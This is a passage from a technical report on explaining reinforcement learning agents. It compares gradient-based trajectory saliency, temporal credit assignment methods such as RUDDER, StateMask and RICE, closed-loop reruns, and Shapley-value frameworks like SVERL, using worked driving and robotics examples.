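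If no differentiable simulator exists, one can train a network to predict the next state and differentiate the network, at the risk of inheriting its errors. Another option is to run the episode twice with a small error δ of opposite sign in one input, and use the difference:

$$\frac{dJ}{do_{t,i}} \approx \frac{J(o_{t,i} + \delta) - J(o_{t,i} - \delta)}{2\delta}.$$

This *finite difference* works with any simulator that can restart from the same state with the same random numbers. *Sounding the Black Box* (2026) trains networks inside simulators that can only run forwards, using two runs for each direction it tests. At two runs per input, a 32-step episode with 15 sensor readings per step would need 960 runs, and scoring every pixel of a video this way is impractical.

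Finite differences are also possible on real machines, but no two physical runs are identical. In *Physical Derivatives* (2022), Mehrjou, Soleymani and colleagues measured how the path of a robot finger changed when they slightly altered its controller's settings. Some runs were delayed copies of others, and some differed in ways no time shift could explain. They aligned the delayed runs, divided space into small cells to reduce the remaining noise, and fitted a statistical model to many random changes. Sensor errors would raise the same difficulty, since the effect of a very small δ gets lost in the noise and a large δ no longer measures a derivative.

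### Contacts, discrete actions and random policies

A derivative can be correct for one run without showing the effect on expected return. Suppose the vehicle passes the van with 10 cm to spare on average, and random gusts shift its path with a standard deviation of 10 cm. It hits the van in about 16% of runs and loses 10 points each time. In almost every run, a tiny change in steering doesn't affect whether it hits the van, so the derivative of the penalty is zero. Yet moving the average path 1 cm closer to the van lowers the expected return by about 0.25 points.

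*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) shows that averaging over more runs doesn't fix this, because the average of many zeros is zero. Simulators often replace a sudden contact with a steep but continuous one, such as a stiff spring, which makes the average correct in principle. But this introduces a problem the paper calls *empirical bias*. Suppose the derivative is 1,000 in one run out of a thousand and zero in the others. The true average is 1, but about 90% of batches of 100 runs contain only zeros, so their estimates look precise but are wrong.

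Softening contacts makes the derivatives smoother but the system less realistic. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) describes the same trade-off in robot simulation, where the gradients become highly variable as the contact model approaches real physics. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that empirical bias mattered little in standard robot training tasks, where controlling the gradients' variance was enough. This is less reassuring for explanations, because the collision itself may be what someone wants explained.

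Discrete actions cause the same problem inside the policy. If the vehicle always takes the action with the highest score, a small change in a pixel usually leaves the action unchanged, and the derivative is zero. If the policy chooses at random, we can differentiate the probabilities instead. For a policy without memory, the effect of the observation on the expected value of the rewards from step t onwards is

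$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[J]}{\partial o_t} = \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi(a \mid o_t)}{\partial o_t}\; Q(x_t, a).$$

In the report's first example, the Q-value was 20 for steering left and −8 for going straight. If a brighter pixel raises the probability of steering left by 0.001, the expected return rises by 0.001 × 28 = 0.028. The formula doesn't use derivatives of the environment, so contacts don't affect it, but it requires the true Q-values, which have to come from many reruns or from an estimate.

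When continuous actions are random, one can record the random numbers, hold them fixed and differentiate as before. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting derivative is exact for that draw, but the derivative of the expected outcome still requires averaging over many draws.

### Exploding gradients

In the trailer example, each step back in time multiplies λ by 1.2. Over 100 decisions, the derivative of the final angle with respect to the first observation would be about 20 million. By that figure, a sensor error of a thousandth of a degree would turn the trailer by 20,000 degrees. A real trailer would jackknife long before that, so the derivative predicts the effect only of errors too small to matter.

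With many state variables, the multiplier becomes a matrix, and a long product of such matrices tends to grow exponentially when their largest eigenvalues exceed 1 in magnitude. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observed this in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The gradient's variance grew exponentially with the length of the run, even though the average outcome changed smoothly with the policy's weights. They couldn't train a useful policy by differentiating through 400 steps. When they cut the gradient at regular intervals, the robot learned to walk, but only if the interval length was within a narrow range.

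Trained policies can also be sensitive to small disturbances. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the *Lyapunov exponent* of several simulated robots, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which a tiny disturbance grows at each step. For comparison, the exponent is −0.69 for the vehicle in its lane, where disturbances shrink, and 0.18 for the trailer, where they grow. Three standard algorithms all produced positive exponents in walking and running tasks, although the exponents were zero when the robots took no actions. In one case, changing a walking robot's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees changed its total reward and made its movements clearly diverge from the original run after about 50 steps.

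These systems were *chaotic*, meaning that nearby runs separate exponentially but stay within a limited range. For such a robot, trajectory saliency would tend to give early observations very large scores, and almost any early disturbance would change the details of the run. A smoother target, such as the average return over many runs with random disturbances, may be more informative. Metz and colleagues note that estimates based only on the outcomes of such runs can be less noisy than averaged gradients, but they take more computation as the number of inputs grows.

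Sensitivities don't always explode. Wang and colleagues use a drone simulation in which positions add up instead of multiplying, and they prove that the sensitivities grow at most polynomially when the actions are held fixed. They warn that feedback from the policy can add further growth.

### Replacing the future with a value estimate

A common way to avoid a long product is to differentiate through only H steps and let a learned value function stand in for the rest:

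$$J \approx \sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} r(x_k, a_k) + V(x_{t+H}).$$

The backward recursion then starts from $\lambda_{t+H} = \partial V/\partial x$ instead of from the end of the episode. Training methods often use this approach. With an estimated Q-value, one doesn't even need a simulator:

$$\frac{dJ}{do_t} \approx \frac{\partial Q(x_t, a_t)}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o_t}.$$

The disadvantage is that a good estimate of a function can have a bad derivative. *ARC* (2022) proves that the error in the derivative can be arbitrarily large however accurate the estimate is, by adding a tiny, rapid wave to the true function. In the lane example, the final position is 0.125 times the position after the first decision. Suppose a network estimates it as

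$$0.125\,x + 0.01\sin(100x).$$

The estimate is never wrong by more than a centimetre. But at x = 0 its derivative is 1.125 instead of 0.125, so the first observation would look nine times as important as it is.

Value networks usually learn by reducing the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between one estimate and the reward plus the next estimate. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) shows that a small gap doesn't guarantee useful derivatives, and proposes training networks to reduce the error in the derivatives.

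The shortcut can also lose the information that trajectory saliency is meant to capture. If the value network receives only the camera image, its derivative is the same whether a kerb or a ditch lies just out of view, so it can't show whether a steering error is harmless or disastrous. A few finite-difference reruns at the highest-scoring steps would be a sensible check.

### Credit through memory and through physical states

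Gradients through a closed loop with memory travel along several routes. In *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, Li, Huang and Duan (2026) tested a version of the assumption that the route with the largest gradient is the most important. They did this while training policies to fly a simulated quadrotor along a moving reference path. The policies were small transformers that stored a representation of each observation and read it at later steps. Episodes lasted 32 steps of 0.05 seconds.

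When a later error sends a gradient back into memory, the gradient can change how the network summarises what it stores, which they call *representation credit*. It can also pass through the stored observation to the physical state at that time, and from there to the earlier actions that produced the state, which they call *closed-loop credit*. In the simplest case, the policy stores $n_j = w x_j$ and later acts on $a_t = u n_j$. The product rule separates the two:

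$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial n_j}\frac{dn_j}{dw} = \underbrace{u\,x_j}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{u\,w\,\frac{dx_j}{dw}}_{\text{closed loop}}.$$

Li and colleagues blocked these routes with an operation that leaves a number unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. Blocking a route therefore changed a policy's training updates but not how it flew with given weights. They trained each version for 1,000 updates from 16 random starting points. The table shows the average increase in final tracking error compared with unrestricted training.

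| Gradient blocked | Exact velocity | Noise of 0.05 m/s | Noise of 0.20 m/s | Hidden velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation credit | −0.2% | −0.9% | 12.6% | 26.1% |
| Closed-loop credit | 0.2% | 6.3% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| All credit through memory | −0.2% | 3.3% | 26.9% | 33.9% |
| Every path through an observation | 75.0% | 51.5% | 74.1% | 106.5% |

Credit through memory made little difference when the policy received its exact velocity. It mattered much more when the velocity was very noisy or hidden, because the policy then had to infer its velocity from past observations.

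They then weakened the physical route by multiplying the gradient by 0.8 at each step back from one state to the previous one. With velocity hidden, the harm from blocking closed-loop credit disappeared (−1.4%), while the harm from blocking representation credit rose to 34%. They had chosen 0.8 after seeing the first results, so they repeated the comparison with 16 new starting points. In 14 of the 16, the harm from blocking closed-loop credit fell by more than the harm from blocking representation credit.

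The result didn't hold in the other systems tested. In a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, blocking closed-loop credit alone raised the median error by only 0.3%, so the weakening had almost no added error to remove. Training a cart to balance a pole was too unstable for a comparison.

The size of a gradient part did not predict how much harm blocking it did. With velocity noise of 0.05 m/s, the representation part was 1.74 times as large as the full gradient, yet blocking it did no harm. A part can be larger than the full gradient because the parts can cancel each other. With velocity hidden, the closed-loop part was more than twice as large as the representation part, but blocking it did less harm than blocking the representation part in the first 16 runs. This example is weaker because the harm was almost equal in the new runs. A fully observed model of ship movements also showed no clear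 relationship between size and harm.

These results concern training. The gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights at one moment, while the performance losses from blocking credit build up over 1,000 updates. These losses also depend on when training stops. In eight runs with twice as many updates and noise of 0.20 m/s, the performance loss from blocking closed-loop credit fell from 15% to 5.8%, while the loss from blocking representation credit rose from 14% to 22%. For a finished policy, the derivative does predict the effect of a sufficiently small change in an observation, so these results don't show that trajectory saliency is wrong in that case.

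A high saliency score is therefore poor evidence about what the agent needed in order to learn its behaviour. The cancellation between routes also matters for explanations, because it occurs in finished policies too. When the trailer shifts before the first reading, each degree of shift would by itself add 2.592 degrees to the final angle, but the controller's reaction takes away 0.518. Neither number alone gives the overall effect, which is 2.074 degrees.

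In the last row of the table, every path through an observation is blocked, so training does not account for how the policy's reactions change later states. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why the error rose so much. If those reactions matter that much in the quadrotor, saliency computed with later actions frozen would probably be misleading there, although Li and colleagues did not measure saliency.

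## Dividing credit for an outcome among the steps

When a delivery vehicle arrives late, its owner probably wants to know which moments of the trip made it late. *Temporal credit assignment* is the problem of deciding how responsible each earlier step was for a later outcome. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961. It matters for training because an agent learns faster if it knows which of its actions to repeat. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers agree on the informal idea but measure credit in many ways.

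### Three kinds of important step

Suppose the vehicle's return is 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late. At a fork it takes the short road, as it always does, because the long road would make it late. Next, a roadside sign shows that the bridge ahead is open. The bridge is closed half the time, and when it is closed the vehicle is late whatever it does. The sign does not affect the policy's actions. Finally, glare on the camera turns the wheel by 5 degrees, but the vehicle corrects the error and arrives on time.

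| Step | Change in the expected return | Return lost by acting differently | Sensitivity of the action to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the short road | 0 | 1 in this run, 0.5 on average | None |
| Passing the sign | +0.5 | 0 | None |
| Steering through glare | 0 | 0 | High |

Each column picks out a different step. The expected return doesn't change at the fork because it is already based on the vehicle taking the short road, as it always does. The sign is a chance event that the vehicle only observes. It changes the expected return, but no action at that step could have changed the result. The glare has the only bright saliency map, but it affected neither the expected return nor the result. A closed-loop derivative would correctly give the glare a low score, but it would miss the fork, since no small change in the image would have sent the vehicle down the other road.

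### Credit from changes in a predicted return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train an LSTM to predict the final return at every step from what has happened so far. The credit for each step is the change in the prediction g:

$$h_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad g_0 = 0.$$

For a run with predictions of 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, the credits are 0.2, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.3. They add up to the last prediction because the earlier predictions cancel out. If the actual return differs from the last prediction, RUDDER adds the difference as a correction at the end. The first credit of 0.2 may only reflect the average return across episodes, so it isn't evidence that the first step achieved anything.

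RUDDER trains the agent on these credits instead of the delayed reward, which gives it feedback much sooner. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the substitution doesn't change which policies are best. They also show that, without discounting and with a single reward at the end, the ideal credit is on average the difference between consecutive Q-values. We can split this difference in two:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = \underbrace{V(s_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)}_{\text{advantage}}.$$

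The first part is luck, which is how much the outcome of the action differed from what was expected, such as when the agent finds the bridge open. The second is how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average. At the sign, the whole 0.5 comes from luck.

This mixture does no harm in training. Every action the vehicle might take on seeing the open bridge gets the same extra 0.5, so the bonus can't make it prefer one action to another. In an explanation of a single run, however, the bonus would make it look as if the vehicle had done something right at the sign.

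The advantage also has a drawback, because it shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable. If the vehicle took the short road only 80% of the time, the value at the fork would be 0.4 and the advantage of the short road would be 0.1. For a vehicle that always takes the short road, the advantage is zero.

### Attributing the final prediction to earlier steps

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also consider making one prediction from the complete sequence and dividing it among the steps with integrated gradients or relevance propagation. They reject plain gradients because these measure sensitivity, not contribution.

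The two approaches treat later events differently. Suppose the return is 1 only if the vehicle picks up a parcel and then finds the customer at home, each of which happens half the time. The prediction starts at 0.25, rises to 0.5 if the vehicle picks up the parcel, and then ends at 1 if the customer is home or 0 if not. The table leaves out the starting 0.25. For integrated gradients, it uses a baseline of no parcel and no customer.

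| | Parcel, customer at home | Meeting the customer | Parcel, customer out | Missing the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With integrated gradients, the credit for picking up the parcel depends on whether the customer is later at home. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer to assign credit by changes in prediction, because credit that depends on later events makes a noisy training signal. They add that errors in consecutive predictions tend to cancel. Hindsight is less clearly a fault in an explanation, since picking up the parcel made no difference to the outcome of the run in which the customer was out.

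Any return predictor can also miss an early cause whose effects remain visible. If the parcel stays in view on the back seat, the network can predict the return from the latest image without using the pick-up. RUDDER reduces this problem by giving the network the differences between consecutive observations, so the pick-up stands out when it happens. In Atari games, though, the network also receives the current frame.

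### What the RUDDER experiments measured

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks with delayed rewards. In one, an agent on a 31 × 31 grid loses a little reward for each step towards a bomb, but visiting the bomb gives it a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. RUDDER learned significantly faster than every comparison method in all three tasks, across 100 trials of each.

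The results on 52 Atari games were less decisive. RUDDER learned faster than the same training algorithm without it in 32 games and more slowly in 20. Its final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23. It did considerably better in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues had selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, where the original reward came only at the end, RUDDER credited the actions that steered the ball into the pins in an example episode.

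These experiments show that the credits can help an agent learn, but not that each credit is correct. A task with known causes allows a stricter check. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, used such a task, based on an example from the RUDDER paper. An agent sees a watch from one of four brands and decides whether to repair it. For the next 50 steps its actions have no effect, while random transport problems reduce the profit.

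Under the task's parameters, repairing the watch gains 3.5 on average for two brands and loses 1.5 for the other two. The transport costs vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11, so the effect of the decision is hard to see in any single run. RUDDER can help by assigning each transport problem to the step where it happens. The more expensive kind of problem costs 7 and has a 5% chance of occurring at each step, so an ideal prediction of the return would fall by 6.65 when it occurs and rise by 0.35 when it doesn't.

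Selvakumar compared RUDDER with a method that tests which parts of the state change more often under one action than the other. In all 20 training runs, the second method correctly found that the agent controlled only whether the watch was repaired. It then compared the average returns of the two actions for each brand. Both methods reached 95% correct decisions in every run, but the second took 1,532 episodes on average, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER.

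The first test shows only what the agent controls, not whether it affects the return. The second part provides the causal evidence, because the method chooses between the two actions at random until it has tried each 60 times. This amounts to a randomised experiment for each brand, which is easy with two actions and one decision but much harder with camera input and thousands of steps.

Language agents have no short list of state variables to test, so Selvakumar instead gave more weight to tool calls that change something. The success rate rose from 35% to 46%, but each method was trained only once.

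### Sending value back through memory

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, assign credit using an agent's memory. Their agent stores a summary of every step and later retrieves the summaries that help it choose actions or predict the return. *Temporal Value Transport* treats a strong retrieval as a sign that the remembered step mattered. If a strong retrieval happens at step t′, the method adds an artificial reward to earlier steps:

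$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat V_{t'+1},$$

where $w_{t'}[t]$ is the share of attention on the memory of step t, $\hat V$ is the predicted return, and α, set to 0.9, limits how much value the method sends back. If the predicted return is 8 and 60% of the attention is on one moment, that moment receives an extra reward of 4.3. The method skips very recent steps, because ordinary training already reaches those.

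In the Key-to-Door task, the agent has five seconds to find a key, then spends 30 seconds collecting apples worth 5 points each, and finally reaches a locked door with 10 points behind it. The agent makes 15 decisions a second and multiplies future rewards by 0.96 per decision, so 10 points that are 30 seconds away count for about a ten-millionth of a point. Only the agent with value transport reliably learned to collect the key, although a simpler agent without discounting could learn the task when the apple rewards varied little.

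Hung and colleagues describe how the successful agent learned. It first picked up the key by chance in a few episodes. At the door, it learned to retrieve the memory of the first room because having the key predicted a reward. Retrieving that memory then sent value back to the actions that had led to the key.

Retrieving a memory shows that it was useful for prediction or action, not that the remembered action caused anything. In another task from Hung and colleagues, the agent starts in front of a coloured square and must later choose the matching colour. It learned to retrieve those first moments, even though it didn't need to act to see the square. Transporting value to those moments would reward whatever it happened to be doing then. Hung and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false links. In two of three ordinary tasks, value transport lowered final performance.

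They also made a saliency map of the return prediction in Key-to-Door. For the pixel at (x, y), they combined the derivatives for the three colour channels c:

$$g_t^{x,y} = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{3}\left|\frac{\partial \hat V_t}{\partial I_t^{x,y,c}}\right|^2}.$$

After smoothing the map slightly, they divided every score by the 97th percentile over all pixels and all steps of the episode. This keeps frames comparable without letting one extreme pixel darken the rest. However, all pixels in the top 3% have the same full brightness.

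The key stood out clearly in the two frames shown. This means the agent's prediction was sensitive to seeing the key, as one would expect once training had attached value to it. The map doesn't measure how much picking up the key changed the return.

### Other models that predict the return

EDGE and AIRS, both described in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, apply return prediction to already-trained agents. To explain the policy as a whole, EDGE collects a set of trajectories and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similarity to known examples, to relate states to rewards. AIRS trains a neural network to estimate how much each state contributed to the final reward of one trajectory. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach, predicting returns from video and then using masks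 to find the states that the prediction depends on.

These methods don't need to rerun the agent, which is useful when only recordings exist. But Cheng and colleagues warn that the methods' accuracy depends on the quality of the recordings, so they can't reliably judge states that the recordings don't contain. If every recorded vehicle took the short road, no model could learn from those recordings that the long road makes vehicles late.

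### Credit from alternative actions

Another approach is to ask how much the choice of action mattered. The simplest measure is the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

$$\Delta Q(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

In the delivery example, the gap is 0.5 at the fork and 0 at the sign, so the fork gets credit even though the vehicle always chooses the same road there. The gap also fits a small example from Pignatelli and colleagues, in which the first action settles the outcome. All later actions are then optimal, but none deserves special credit because any alternative would have done as well.

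Comparing the best action with the worst can mislead because the worst action can be irrelevant. On a motorway, a vehicle could steer into the barrier at any moment, so every step has a large gap. Some strategy summaries instead compare the best action with the second best. This avoids the problem, but the gap is zero whenever two actions tie for best, even if all the others are disastrous.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to let the agent act or to substitute a random action. The mask learns to substitute random actions while keeping the expected return as close as possible to the original. A step's importance is the probability that the mask lets the agent act.

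Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the training. They assume that in every state a random action is on average no better than the policy's own. Random substitutions can then only lower the expected return or leave it unchanged, so the mask can simply maximise the reward

$$R'_t = R_t + \alpha m_t,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if it substitutes a random action and 0 otherwise. Without the small bonus α, it could do nothing and score perfectly. With α = 0.01, the mask would leave the fork alone, because a random choice there costs 0.25 on average. It would substitute a random action at the sign, where doing so costs nothing. The simplification cut training time by an average of 16.8%.

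### Testing and using the masks

To measure the fidelity of these scores, both papers find the stretch of steps with the highest average importance, replace the actions there with random ones, and record the average change in reward, d. The score is

$$\log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L the length of the run. If randomising 10% of the steps causes half of the largest possible change, the score is 1.6 in natural logarithms. If it causes a tenth of that change, the score is 0.

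Cheng and colleagues report that StateMask had higher fidelity than earlier explanation methods. RICE's simplified mask and StateMask's mask had similar fidelity in tests on 500 trajectories. The fidelity test favours both masks over methods that predict the return, because it uses the same kind of random substitution used to train the masks.

RICE is a more practical test because it uses the important steps to improve the agent. It starts some training episodes from the state that the mask ranks highest in a sampled run and the rest from the normal starting point. It also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The table compares RICE with the same procedure using randomly chosen states from the agent's runs.

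| Task | Reward before | Restarts from random states | Restarts from important states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| One-legged robot | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

The important states were clearly more useful than random ones in the first three tasks. The difference for the robot was small compared with the variation between runs. Restarting only from important states could hurt performance. An earlier method that did so lowered the driving reward to 7.6.

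*RICE* also notes that an important state isn't always a good place to learn, since the agent may already take the best action there. The method needs a simulator that can restart from chosen states, and it helps little if the original agent has explored too few of the useful states.

### Ranking whole trajectories

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, use Q-value gaps to choose which runs to show people. They multiply each gap by a measure of closeness to the goal and average over the run:

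$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \Delta Q(s)\,\left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|.$$

The ranked runs came from throughout training, so they included both good and bad ones. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the five runs with the highest scores had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. Ranking by the gap alone gave a top five that averaged 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the difference was small, with average rewards of −67.8 and −69.0.

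The second factor doesn't always measure closeness to the goal. An Acrobot agent loses a point for nearly every step it takes, so a state's value is roughly minus the number of steps left. The ratio is therefore largest at the start, far from the goal. If the aim is only to find successful runs, sorting all runs by recorded return would be simpler.

Clifford F and colleagues take the best run among those with the highest scores, return to each of its states, forbid the original action, and let the agent continue. In both tasks, every alternative to the run chosen by their measure had a worse result. Some alternatives to the run chosen by the gap alone did better than the original.

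These reruns show directly what happened after a different action, but the original run was chosen for its excellent outcome and may have benefited from lucky random choices that the reruns didn't repeat. Rerunning the original action as well would show how much of the difference in outcome came from the action. Clifford F and colleagues add that the method explains less about a fully trained agent, because most of its runs are nearly identical.

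### Luck, redundant steps and forced moves

We can compare the measures on three difficult cases. The first is the sign that shows a bridge is open. In the second, the vehicle always stops at two charging stations, although one charge is enough. In the third, the vehicle is on a one-way street with only one available action.

| Case | Change in prediction | Q-value gap | Random-action mask |
|---|---|---|---|
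| Luck | +0.5 | 0 | Unimportant |
| Two redundant charges | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | One important, one not |
| Forced move | 0 | 0 | Unimportant |

Input sensitivity could have almost any value in the first two cases. A policy might respond strongly to the sign or the charging stations even if its response makes no difference. In the third case, the probability of the only available action is always 1, so its sensitivity is zero.

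Only the change in prediction gives credit for luck. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a measure called *hindsight advantage* that avoids this while still using the outcome of the run. It compares how often the policy takes an action in a state with how often it took that action in runs that ended with the same return z:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s, z)}\right) z.$$

On-time and late runs contain the same mix of actions at the sign, so the credit there is zero. If the vehicle takes the short road 80% of the time, every on-time run still includes that road, and the credit is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the vehicle always takes the short road, the credit is zero.

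In the example with two charging stations, the Q-value gap gives neither stop any credit, because skipping either one alone is harmless. If the vehicle stopped at each station only half the time, the prediction would start at 0.75, rise to 1 after the first charge and stay there, so the first stop would get all the credit. The mask can randomise one stop safely, but randomising both leaves the vehicle without a charge a quarter of the time. The mask therefore keeps one of the stops, chosen arbitrarily. As in the refund example, Shapley values would split the credit equally.

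Pignatelli and colleagues use the term *dilution of credit* for the general problem that no single decision is necessary when many routes lead to success. A step with low credit may therefore belong to a group of steps that was necessary as a whole.

People also use "forced move" for a choice with only one good option. Suppose only one of ten steering settings keeps the vehicle on the road at a bend. The Q-value gap is 1, and a random action would lose 0.9 on average, so both the gap and the mask rank the step as important. But the prediction doesn't change if the vehicle always steers correctly. Whether the step deserves credit depends on the purpose. A safety engineer would want to know about it, but someone comparing two competent drivers might not.

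### Which methods give causal credit

The difference between two true Q-values is a causal effect, the average change in the return from taking one action instead of another and then following the policy. To estimate it from recorded runs, we need examples of both actions and a record of everything that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. An agent's own runs meet the second condition if we record every input its policy uses, because its actions depend only on those inputs and on random numbers.

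Recordings of human drivers may not meet this condition. Suppose a driver hears an ambulance that no sensor records, brakes, and then arrives late because the ambulance blocks the road. The data would make braking look like a cause of lateness. Pignatelli and colleagues describe Q-values as measures of correlation, and they credit only two of the ten measures they compare with causal elements. Their description fits Q-values learned from recordings like these, but it is too pessimistic for accurate Q-values learned from the agent's own varied actions.

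An action's effect also depends on what the agent does next. As Pignatelli and colleagues point out, picking up a key isn't meaningful if the agent never opens the door. A Q-value gap can therefore be zero for an action that would be valuable under a better policy.

Masks and reruns change actions directly, so their results are causal to the extent that the simulator is accurate. For a mask, the result applies to the whole set of randomised steps, not to each one separately. RICE's version also assumes that random actions are no better than the policy's. Suppose the vehicle always takes the long road by mistake. A random choice would raise its expected return from 0 to 0.25, so the mask would randomise the fork and label it unimportant, even though that decision made the vehicle late. StateMask's original objective would discourage this, because it penalises any change in the return, including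 an improvement.

RUDDER, Temporal Value Transport, EDGE and AIRS find steps that predict the return, but a step can predict the return without causing it. RUDDER comes closest to assigning causal credit. If its predictions are ideal and we compare the average credits of two actions in the same state, the effects of chance cancel and the difference equals the difference in the actions' Q-values. This isn't guaranteed for the credits in a single run.

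Even perfect Q-values are only averages. Taking the short road raises the expected return by 0.5, but in a run where the bridge was open, it meant the agent arrived on time instead of late. To find the effect in that run, we would have to return to the fork, take the other road, and keep the bridge open.

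## Measuring what an input contributed by running the episode again

*Closed-loop re-execution* means running the episode again from the same start with some input altered, letting every later state and action respond, and comparing the outcomes. A simulator that can restart from the same state with the same random numbers makes this possible. The alteration can be large, such as covering the camera completely, whereas a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes.

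Testing a policy on recordings can give a very different answer from running it. *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes a policy that receives camera images but no reading of its arm's state. On recorded demonstrations, its errors were 0.93 to 1.03 times those of the full policy, because the images largely reveal where the arm is. Comparing single actions would therefore have made the arm reading look unimportant, but the policy failed when it had to control the robot itself.

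### Two inputs, either of which is enough

As the flat-function example showed, a derivative can be close to zero even when the input contributes a lot. Removing the input shows its contribution in that case, but removal can also fail when there are two inputs.

Suppose the vehicle has a camera and a distance sensor, and a run scores 1 if the vehicle stops behind the van and 0 if it hits the van. The table shows four reruns for a vehicle that needs only one of the two inputs, and for a vehicle that needs both.

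| Inputs available | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and distance sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Camera only | 1 | 0 |
| Distance sensor only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When either input alone is enough to produce the outcome, removing one changes nothing, so removal gives both a score of zero, as does the derivative. Shapley values split the credit equally, so each input gets one half, as in the refund example.

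*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) shows the same failure in a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. Looking for the smallest part of the input that preserves the output doesn't solve the problem. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested a method that does this on images with two patches, either of which was enough on its own, and the method tended to credit only one. Most of the other methods credited both, but some may have done so only because they credit nearly everything.

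Shapley values also give one half each when both inputs are needed, so they can't distinguish a backup from a partner. The *interaction* between the inputs can:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{camera}) - v(\text{distance}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

It is −1 when either input is enough and +1 when both are needed.

Inputs can also be redundant across steps, like the repeated frames of the cyclist. If seeing the van in any one of three seconds is enough, each second gets a Shapley value of one third.

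*Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 methods that explain a model by simulating the removal of features. With an agent, we also have to decide how long a feature stays hidden.

### The three games in SVERL

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a framework called SVERL, and Beechey and colleagues extended it in 2025. It defines a separate game for behaviour, prediction and outcome. In each, the players are the features of one state s, and the *characteristic function* gives the result when only the features in a set C are known:

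- **Behaviour:** the average action probability over matching states, as defined earlier.
- **Prediction:** the average value estimate over those same states.
- **Outcome:** the expected return when the agent has to act on the features in C alone.

For the outcome, the agent follows the averaged action probabilities from the behaviour game every time it visits s, and its original policy in every other state:

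$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad \mu(a \mid s') = \begin{cases} \tilde\pi^a_s(C) & \text{if } s' = s, \\ \pi(a \mid s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the *local* version. The 2023 paper also defines a *global* version, which hides the features in every state from s onwards. In the example with three glimpses, the local version gives the camera no credit at any moment, because the vehicle still sees the van at the other two. The global version gives the camera full credit but doesn't show when it mattered. *BXRL* adapts the method to explain any measure of behaviour instead of the return.

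A gridworld from the 2025 paper shows how the local version works. The agent loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The best policy goes east from state 1 and north from every other state. If both coordinates are hidden, the agent goes east with probability 1/7, the share of time it normally spends in state 1. In state 1, going north loses a point and leaves the agent where it is, with its coordinates still hidden. Going east leads to state 2, where the expected return is 7. The expected return v from state 1 therefore satisfies v = −1 + (1/7) × 7 + (6/7)v, so v = 0.

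| Known coordinates | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 6.83 |
| x only | 6 | 7 |
| y only | 4 | 6.5 |
| Both | 6 | 7 |
| **Shapley value of x** | 4 | 0.33 |
| **Shapley value of y** | 2 | −0.17 |

The y-coordinate has a negative score in state 2 because state 1 has the same y. An agent that knows only y is more likely to go east by mistake than an agent that knows nothing.

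### Why explaining a value estimate doesn't explain the outcome

Many earlier studies applied Shapley values to an agent's value network. Beechey and colleagues argue that this can't explain the agent's performance, because the network estimates the return of an agent that sees every feature, and hiding a feature from the network doesn't change what the agent does.

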